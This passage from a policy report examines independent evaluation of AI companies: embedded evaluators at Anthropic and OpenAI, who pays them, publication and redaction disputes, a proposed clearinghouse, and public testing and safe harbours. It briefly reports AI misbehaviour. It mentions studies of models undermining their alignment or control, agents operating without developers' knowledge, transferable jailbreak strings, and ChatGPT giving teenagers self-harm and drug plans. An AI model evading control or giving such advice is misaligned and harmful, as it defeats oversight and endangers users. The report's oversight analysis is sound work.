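METR's investigation at OpenAI would have failed at least two of these conditions, because the researchers could not search internal systems and OpenAI had broad rights to redact. As The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) notes, METR and Brundage's institute AVERI belong to the forum, so some of the organisations behind the letter could benefit from the demand it creates. That does not make the conditions unreasonable, and most would make the evaluators' work easier for readers to judge.

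### What has happened since

Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI followed in November with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the projects, which the table compares with METR's earlier work.

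| Evaluator | Company | Date | Size | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents |
| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI | July–August 2026 | Three people, six days | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Announced November 2026 | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control |
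| Transluce | OpenAI | Announced November 2026 | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Apollo's team will look for this behaviour in training, evaluations and internal use, and will study whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If Apollo finds no problem, that explanation would help readers judge whether there was none or whether Apollo lacked the access to find it.

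The OpenAI projects are much larger than METR's first visits, but they fall short of what Altman promised. Apollo describes its access as "scoped." NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of evaluators and the subjects they will study, but agreed that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies promised in that accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which they could do without giving anyone an employee's access.

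The EU may eventually set clearer expectations for embedded evaluations. On 27 November the European Commission invited experts to submit proposals for them ahead of an AI Office workshop in January 2027. The AI Office is asking what evaluators should be able to see, how long they should stay and how to settle disputes when they want to widen an investigation. It also asks how to judge the experience of evaluators whose best work is confidential, and who should grade them. The Code of Practice already calls for state-of-the-art model evaluations. If the AI Office decides that these include embedded work, its conclusions could affect what companies must offer outside evaluators in Europe.

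### Few evaluators, close to their hosts

METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies have chosen it again. It is an obvious choice because few organisations have the skills for this work. But if METR overlooks a type of problem at one company, it may well overlook it at the other. Embedded work could also take staff away from testing models before release.

Evaluators who want a company to invite them back have a reason to avoid upsetting it. Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard cannot prevent companies from using future access to influence current findings. METR's account of its own drafting suggests the concern is realistic, even when the company pays nothing and makes no threat. Companies that host evaluators voluntarily also take on legal and reputational risks that less open competitors avoid, which gives evaluators a defensible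 reason to be gentle with them.

Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months could become more sympathetic to them. Regular rotation would reduce this risk, but new evaluators would have to learn the company's systems, and METR's confusion over an agent's name shows how easily newcomers can make mistakes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that where rotation is impractical, colleagues outside the company could review the findings. That seems a good compromise, provided the company lets those colleagues see the evidence.

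The hardest problem is that outsiders cannot repeat the work. Anyone with an account can rerun a test on a released model, but readers of METR's report cannot see most of the transcripts or use the model that produced them. Goyal and colleagues distinguish a small group of embedded evaluators, who have deep access, from a much larger group of auditors, who have less access but more independence. These auditors could check some of the embedded evaluators' findings on released models, but not a claim about a company's internal monitoring. For the most serious findings, companies should preserve the data and let a second organisation analyse it without seeing the first team's conclusions.

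## Who pays evaluators, and who decides what they may publish?

Readers who cannot repeat an evaluation have to judge whether the evaluators were free to report what they found. A company can influence findings through payment, but also by choosing the evaluator, ending the relationship or cutting material from the report. METR takes no money from AI companies, but a company that disliked its conclusions could still decline to invite it back.

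### Four ways to fund an evaluation

| Source of money | Example | Who selects the evaluator | Who can end the relationship | Main risk to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested company | Anthropic pays Faculty | The company | The company | The evaluator softens findings to keep the contract |
| Philanthropy | METR | Donors choose whom to fund, and the company chooses whom to admit | Donors or the company | The evaluator softens findings to keep its access |
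| Government | AI Security Institute | The government | The government, or the company if testing is voluntary | Officials put political pressure on the evaluator |
| A pooled levy | Proposals only | Whoever runs the pool | Whoever runs the pool, or the company if joining is voluntary | The companies jointly control the pool |

Faculty could please Anthropic without falsifying anything, by describing a problem in milder words or by no longer looking for problems once it had enough for a report. Anthropic's criteria for independent evaluators rule out holding equity in the company and depending on it financially. Accenture, Faculty's parent company, looks fairly safe by that test. Even if Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years all went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the money would matter far more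 to Faculty and to the managers responsible for the contract. Accenture also makes its money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so an alarming report on a leading model could hurt its sales.

METR has the most developed alternative to funding from AI companies. According to its *Updates*, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It names more than a dozen supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street. METR could probably survive losing any one of them, unless that donor gives a very large share of its funding. Donors still influence which risks evaluators study, and a topic may go unevaluated if no foundation is interested in it.

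Companies can put pressure on METR through access. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without their developers' knowledge. Under the terms described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies could not veto the public report, but any company could withdraw without explanation before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also chose not to contest most redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR says it made some of these choices because it needs good relations with the companies.

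METR has nevertheless published criticism. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automating AI research was low. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too poorly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access five months later. That is good evidence that an evaluator can criticise Anthropic's reasoning and be invited back, although METR might have risked more by concluding that a model was dangerous.

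Government funding makes evaluators independent of companies and donors but exposes them to political pressure. The US testing centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Public funding also does not give evaluators a right to test a company's models. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute in September, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

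Under a pooled levy, companies pay into a common fund and someone else hires the evaluators. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokerage firms fund and the federal securities regulator oversees. An evaluator paid by such a body would have less reason to please any single company. It might still avoid findings that would embarrass all of them, such as a weakness in a safety method they all use, especially if the companies appointed the body's board.

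### What happens when the audited party pays?

Companies have paid their own auditors for more than a century. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for services other than the audit. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts, and Andersen collapsed soon afterwards. Enron's payments were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a large firm's total income is a poor guide to how hard its local partners will try to keep a client. The same caution applies to judging Accenture by its total income.

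The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and made independent directors responsible for choosing the auditor. The Act also created a board, funded mainly by a levy on listed companies, to inspect auditors' work. These changes reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it, because the audited company still pays the auditor.

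The best evidence on what happens when someone removes it comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and sent the results to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the rest to hire and pay their own auditors as before.

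The new system made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, a step called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

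Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement did not come just from choosing more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

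This is strong evidence that the old arrangement corrupted the audits. It is weaker evidence about which change to copy, because the researchers introduced the changes together. Random assignment without back-checks might have removed auditors' reason to lie without giving them a reason to measure carefully.

Back-checks would be harder for AI evaluations than for Gujarat's emissions audits, because two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is deceptive, while two engineers using the same instrument on the same chimney should get similar readings. A second team could still rerun a sample of tests on a released model, or reread a sample of transcripts from an embedded evaluation. Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant for high emissions, whereas an AI company may face no penalty after an honest but unfavourable report. Better audits alone might therefore change an AI company's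 behaviour less than a plant's.

### What the companies promised, and what they sought

In September 2026 Amodei also said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

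Both companies worried that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring the evaluators from working at another company at the same time.

The worry is reasonable, but it mostly does not justify control over reports. An evaluator who wanted to help a rival could do so in private conversation or by taking a job there. Confidentiality agreements, waiting periods and limits on who knows what deal with that danger better. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for unreleased models. Only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's model they are testing. Control over publication does guard against a rival learning something from the report, but companies can prevent that by removing particular facts.

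Observers would also make the evaluation worse, because employees are unlikely to describe safety problems frankly while a colleague takes notes. The ban on working at two companies would do little harm if it covered only individuals, but a ban covering whole organisations would prevent METR from working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which it has now agreed to do.

According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish until at least 5 October. By 8 October, one of Reuters' sources thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on from that position.

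Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

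Anthropic's exception for new firms is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A new firm may well misunderstand a model, but Anthropic could send corrections that the firm would be free to reject. Anthropic pays Faculty, and if it treats Faculty as a new firm, it can also block Faculty's reports.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, two days after Reuters published its story. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the six METR evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

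### Can a company remove facts without controlling conclusions?

A company can ask an evaluator to leave out the size of a training run without asking it to understate a risk. But the fact a company most wants to hide may be the main evidence for the evaluator's conclusion. A person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that such cases can lead to arguments and redactions.

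METR's first major report after the October agreement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. The report says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had trouble even describing some of the cuts without revealing what they contained.

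METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. This makes the redactions matter more, because readers have to trust METR's judgement on a question where experts who saw the evidence could reasonably disagree.

However, Anthropic does not seem to have softened the conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a finding Anthropic would have had good reason to remove if it controlled the conclusions.

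The terms of evaluators' agreements differ a good deal. Those for Apollo Research's work at OpenAI come from Apollo's own summary, which Mowshowitz quotes.

| Evaluation | What the company could do | What the evaluator could do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Redact non-public information, or withdraw silently before approving any | Publish the report without approval and mention redactions that it considered highly relevant |
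| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Review and approve the whole post | Tell readers about the approval |
| METR's research assessment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Say whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo's project at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Explain how redactions affect the conclusions |

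Apollo also agreed not to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction could matter more than the redactions. If an engineer said that managers had ignored a warning and left no written record, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions, but it probably couldn't tell them what the engineer had said.

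Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which joined METR's investigation at OpenAI, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for basing a report's conclusion on facts that the report does not state. He does not mean this as an insult, since the method lets companies share more than they could publish. He also says that Redwood depends much less than some assessors on official relationships with developers and could survive losing them.

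Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, worries more about hidden evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too immature for outsiders to "verify" companies' safety claims. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, so they need to see the evidence and argue about it.

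Her argument is persuasive for questions of judgement, such as how fast AI is accelerating research, but weaker for simple facts. If METR reported that a company's monitors had been switched off for a week, most readers could take its word for it.

Someone other than the company should decide disputed redactions. Evaluators can already do part of this job, but they need somebody to appeal to when they think a redaction is unjustified. For a review in March, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a report on sabotage risk. An evaluator who has read the missing text can tell readers whether it supports the company's argument and whether the reason for hiding it is plausible.

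### Friends, spouses and shared beliefs

Some critics think METR would be too close to AI companies even if the companies had no say over its reports. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives see existing evaluators as too closely tied to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR. Critics have also singled out METR staff for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put a lot of money into reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe.

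In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also considers METR too small to check Anthropic, and points out that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has.

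METR told Axios that it takes no funding from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Others in the field said that AI research has always been a small, close-knit community and people from the companies are well suited to evaluating models.

The reply about dates is relevant, but it does not cover friendships or jobs that evaluators might want later. Expertise is a good reason to hire former insiders, but it does little to justify letting them evaluate close friends or a recent employer.

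Critics often combine the social and ideological objections, although social ties and ideology would lead to opposite errors. An evaluator with friends at Anthropic might understate the company's problems, while one who joined the field because they feared catastrophe might overstate the danger. Disclosure and recusal can reduce the first problem. Having organisations with different views examine the same evidence is a better protection against the second, because evaluators cannot recuse themselves from their beliefs.

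Hiring commercial firms would avoid some of these ties but create others. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients, is harder to accuse of ideology but has customers to please. An evaluator also has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that might buy it. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded evaluators, for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

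### Would a clearinghouse remove the conflicts?

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would stand between AI companies and their auditors. The federation is an American nonprofit that works on science policy. Its scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The US government sets up the clearinghouse and directly oversees AI auditing firms.
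2. The clearinghouse sets minimum standards and accredits the auditors who meet them.
3. AI companies that choose to join pay fees, which fund accredited auditors and help new firms enter the market.
4. The clearinghouse assigns an auditor to each audit, acting as a neutral intermediary.

The clearinghouse would deal well with the conflict of interest in Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, because Anthropic would no longer choose its auditor or pay it directly. An auditor would gain little by going easy on a company that could not give it more work. The Gujarat reform also used central payment and neutral assignment. The clearinghouse would also need back-checks, perhaps with a second accredited firm repeating a sample of each auditor's tests, because otherwise an auditor could collect its fee for careless work.

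The most obvious weakness is that membership would be voluntary. A company that disliked its audits could leave, and the clearinghouse would lose that company's fees. The clearinghouse would then face the pressure that each evaluator faces now, and it might respond by setting easy standards. It would be in a stronger position than METR is today if it had many members and none paid a large share of its budget. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so losing one or two would hurt its finances.

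Having a neutral clearinghouse assign auditors would not settle what they could see or publish. A company could accept whichever auditor the clearinghouse sent and then redact most of the evidence. To prevent this, the clearinghouse could require a standard contract covering access and publication, and appoint a referee with security clearance to rule on disputed redactions.

Personal ties between auditors and AI companies would probably persist. The clearinghouse could refuse accreditation to firms that sell other services to AI companies, and bar auditors from assessing a spouse's employer. But there are so few specialists that strict rules might leave nobody eligible to do some audits. The fees for new firms would help, but training specialists takes years.

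The clearinghouse would also be vulnerable to political pressure. The federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so it wants private auditors to do the testing under federal oversight. But officials could still influence accreditation or steer a friendly auditor towards a favoured company. The White House's reported involvement with CAISSI makes this a practical concern. Assigning auditors by public lottery would make favouritism much harder.

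Companies could adopt part of the scheme before Congress acts. Anthropic has said that pooled funding would be better than paying its evaluator directly. It could put the money for its next evaluation into an independently run fund, let the fund choose the evaluator, and give up the right to approve the report.

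## What can researchers and civil society groups test without a company's permission?

A group that tests an AI product as an ordinary customer does not have to negotiate redactions with the company or risk losing an invitation to test. It sees far less than an evaluator embedded in the company, but many harms to ordinary users appear on the user's screen, where a careful outsider with a small budget can find them.

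The best-known early example is *Gender Shades* (2018). Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament through three companies' systems for identifying gender from a face. The systems misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. All three companies released new versions within seven months, and a follow-up study found that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. This is fairly good evidence that the audit caused the improvement, since general technical progress would have helped all five companies.

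### Methods for a small budget

| Method | What it can show | Usual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated queries to a public product | How often it gives a certain kind of answer | Asking too few different questions; missing a change in the product |
| Paired tests that change one attribute | Whether that attribute affects the result | Changing something else at the same time |
| Test accounts | What a certain kind of customer would see | Inventing a customer who behaves unlike a real one |
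| Data donated by users | What real people received | Treating volunteers as typical users |
| Study of open-weight models | How a model works inside, and what it does without safeguards | Assuming that closed models behave the same way |
| Collection of incidents | That a harm has happened, and sometimes how | Treating the number of reports as a measure of risk |
| Scoring of published documents | What a company discloses or promises | Mistaking good writing for good practice |

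A language model's output is partly random, so a single shocking answer may be rare. Testers should ask each question many times, start a fresh conversation each time, and save every answer with the date and model version. They should also test the product that people use. A company's programming interface is easier to query in bulk than its app, but the app may add its own instructions and filters.

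A group could test whether a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries than men by sending it requests that differ only in the name, as in the hiring audit described earlier. But if "James" sounds older than "Emily," age could explain the gap, so the group should use many men's and women's names.

Chatbot users can often download their past conversations and donate them to researchers. People who have had a bad experience may be more likely to take part, so donations are better for discovering kinds of harm than for estimating how common they are. Collections of reported incidents are also poor evidence of how common harms are. A chatbot with 100 reported incidents may be safer than one with ten if it has 50 times as many users.

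Published documents are free but often very long. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library of the risk assessments and audits that large online platforms must publish under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Users connect the library to an AI assistant, which can find relevant passages and cite the page. This makes it quick to compare companies or years. But the assistant may miss a passage, so someone should read the whole report before claiming that a company ignored a risk.

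### Instacart's price tests

In 2023, Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, began letting retailers test different prices for the same item. A shopper who saw only one price could not tell that a test was under way. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how the advocacy group worked with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union to check for such tests by having 437 shoppers in four cities add the same items to their online carts at the same time. The timing ruled out the possibility that a shop had changed its prices between visits.

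Quartz reported that almost three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price and that every shopper saw pricing tests. Without inside information, the groups got strong evidence that the tests took place, but weaker evidence of how common they were. Instacart said that only ten retail partners took part, which could be true if the researchers had chosen those partners' shops.

The test also could not show why a shopper got a particular price. Instacart might have assigned prices at random or used what it knew about each person. To find out, the groups would have needed the company's records or pairs of accounts that differed in only one respect. Their estimate that the practice could cost a family up to $1,200 a year is less certain, because it depends on how often the same family gets the higher prices.

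The report came out on 9 December 2025. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an investigation the following week, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025). Instacart ended the tests on 22 December. The company conceded that the tests had left some people questioning its prices, Fortune (2025) reported. Consumer Reports credits the joint investigation with ending the tests in *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. The timing supports this claim, although the FTC investigation probably helped.

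### A chatbot and three invented teenagers

In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, created ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. According to the group's *Fake friend* (2025), ChatGPT required parental consent for users under 18 but neither verified ages nor recorded consent. The researchers followed a fixed list of 20 prompts for each persona, covering mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse, and recorded their screens.

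Vilcarino (2025) reports that the researchers then repeated their questions on a larger scale and judged more than half of 1,200 responses harmful. The Associated Press reviewed over three hours of the conversations and reported, in an article published by PBS, that ChatGPT typically gave warnings but went on to offer detailed, personalized plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury.

The study shows convincingly that ChatGPT could give dangerous advice to a user presented as a child, but the percentage is harder to interpret. The three lists of 20 prompts contained 60 different prompts, each of which received about 20 responses on average. The repeats show how consistently ChatGPT answered those 60 prompts, but they are much weaker evidence about the thousands of other ways a teenager might ask for help. The researchers also designed the prompts around dangerous subjects, so the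 percentage does not show that half of teenagers' conversations with ChatGPT are harmful.

A stronger study would have sent the same prompts from adult accounts to show whether ChatGPT was any more careful with a 13-year-old. It would also have had people outside the campaign judge the answers without knowing which account received them.

OpenAI replied that it was still working to refine ChatGPT. The company introduced parental controls in late September, less than two months after the study. By then the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had also sued OpenAI, so it is unclear how much the study contributed to that decision.

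### What affected people know

Neither study required expertise in machine learning, but the testers had to know what to ask. Someone who has recovered from an eating disorder knows that dangerous advice can look like ordinary diet tips, and which phrases people use to avoid mentioning the illness. A laboratory tester without that knowledge might ask only for an obviously dangerous diet and report that the model refused.

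Affected people may also recognise harms that a specialist in AI would overlook. An artist who tested the image generator Midjourney found a "visual plagiarism problem" that a tester who did not know the original works could easily have missed. Independent researchers have found weaknesses in models' safeguards in languages with little training text, which a team testing only in English would miss. People who rely on a service also know what happens after a bad answer. A benefits claimant could explain that a chatbot's mistake about eligibility matters most just before an application deadline.

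Bogen recommends including people without technical expertise in assessments and paying them so they can participate meaningfully. They could choose the situations to test and help decide which answers are harmful. A statistician should still design the sample, because personal experience shows what can go wrong but rarely how often it happens.

### What public tests leave open

A few examples can be enough to disprove a company's claim about its product. Google said it would not show AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, for news or political topics. AlgorithmWatch, a German civil society group, tested them in September 2025. Its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* reports that searches about the German government easily produced them anyway. Several overviews named Olaf Scholz as chancellor, months after he had left office. Companies can change a product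 at any time without telling anyone, so the same searches may give different results later.

In October, AlgorithmWatch found that searches on political topics produced fewer summaries. Google may have been responding to a complaint to the German regulator that AlgorithmWatch had joined earlier that month, but AlgorithmWatch could not rule out other reasons. Testers can at least detect a change like this by asking the same control questions at the beginning and end of a study. If the answers shift, testers should not combine the results from before and after.

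Outsiders also cannot see which safeguard blocked an answer. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) note that a filter may have caught the question, the model may have declined to answer, or the app may have cut off the reply. The difference matters if another company builds a product on the same model without the filter. Outsiders cannot see how people use the product either. The Center for Countering Digital Hate could show what ChatGPT told a fictional teenager, but only OpenAI could estimate how many real teenagers had asked similar questions.

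Open-weight models solve some of these problems, because researchers can keep an unchanged copy and remove the safeguards themselves. But the results may not carry over to closed models. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of text that made those models comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on closed models. The strings worked for most test requests on GPT-3.5 but only about 2% on Claude 2. A flaw found in an open-weight model is therefore a reason to test closed models for it.

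### Account bans and computer-misuse law

Safety testers often have to ask for content that a company forbids. Longpre and colleagues found in early 2024 that leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most sensitive flaws in their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended researchers' accounts, according to Longpre and colleagues. One artist who tested Midjourney lost several accounts without warning and spent hundreds of dollars replacing them. Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made the accounts difficult to replace.

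Fear of losing an account can also influence what researchers study. They may avoid the most offensive or dangerous subjects, especially if they need the same account for other work. Longpre et al. base this on informal discussions with colleagues, so they cannot say how common it is. They also note that they did not hear from people the risk put off entirely.

Lawsuits are a less immediate danger but could be much more expensive. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical protections for copyrighted work. Some violations of either law are crimes. How these laws apply to attacks on AI models is unsettled, but OpenAI has argued in court that The New York Times's research into its model amounted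 to hacking.

The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it may not help someone who studies bias or harmful advice, since neither is clearly a security flaw. Volunteers who use their own accounts normally run much less risk than researchers who pose as fictitious customers or try to defeat safeguards.

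### A safe harbour for researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people for good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for that research. The company could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Approval in advance seems better for a small group, because winning an appeal would not make up for the weeks of testing the group had missed.

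The protection would depend on how researchers behaved, not who they were. A criminal who claimed to be a researcher would gain nothing, because they would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, as Anthropic and Meta were under their 2024 policies. But only governments can protect researchers from criminal charges, for instance for getting a model to generate illegal images.

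Before the proposal was published, OpenAI saw a draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research," although the exact scope remained unclear. The word "academic" could exclude journalists and campaign groups such as the Center for Countering Digital Hate. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

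In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. According to HackerOne, organisations that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else pursues a claim. The standard covers safety research as well as security research, which fixes a major gap in earlier policies. But it applies only to systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, as Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* notes. If a bank adopted it, researchers could test the bank's chatbot, but the developer of the underlying model could still ban them.

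### Reporting a flaw to someone who can fix it

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. AI researchers have had no equally settled procedure. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said at a 2024 workshop that his own process amounted to writing a paper and posting it online (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). If a flaw in a model affects every product built on it, the researcher may not know whom to tell.

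Agreeing on what counts as a flaw can also be hard. A program that exposes passwords is clearly broken, but people may disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss low-calorie diets with a 17-year-old. At the workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a framework called coordinated flaw disclosure. It includes fuller published descriptions of models, automated checks of reported flaws, a process for settling disputes, and a scope that expands as people find new uses for AI. The 2025 paper by Longpre, Appel and colleagues adds a standard report form and a central body that would pass each report to all the companies affected.

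Private disclosure makes the most sense when publication would help an attacker, and is less suitable when the problem is a deliberate business practice. If the consumer groups had told Instacart about their test in advance, the company could have paused its pricing experiments until the shoppers had finished.

### A right to data under EU law

Researchers who depend on a company's goodwill can suddenly lose access to its data. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how Twitter, now X, withdrew free data access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal route to data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated "very large" by the European Commission. The research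 must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, children's wellbeing or fundamental rights.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can get | Data that anyone can see on the service | Data the company holds, if the research needs it |
| Who can apply | Independent researchers, including those at nonprofits | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
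| Who receives the application | The company | A national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator |
| Main conditions | No commercial interests; disclosed funding; secure data handling | The same, plus free publication of results |

An advocacy group that does not qualify as a research organisation could work with a university. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers to consider first whether public data is enough. Ireland matters most because many large technology companies, including OpenAI, have their European base there, and the regulator in a company's home country makes the final decision on non-public data.

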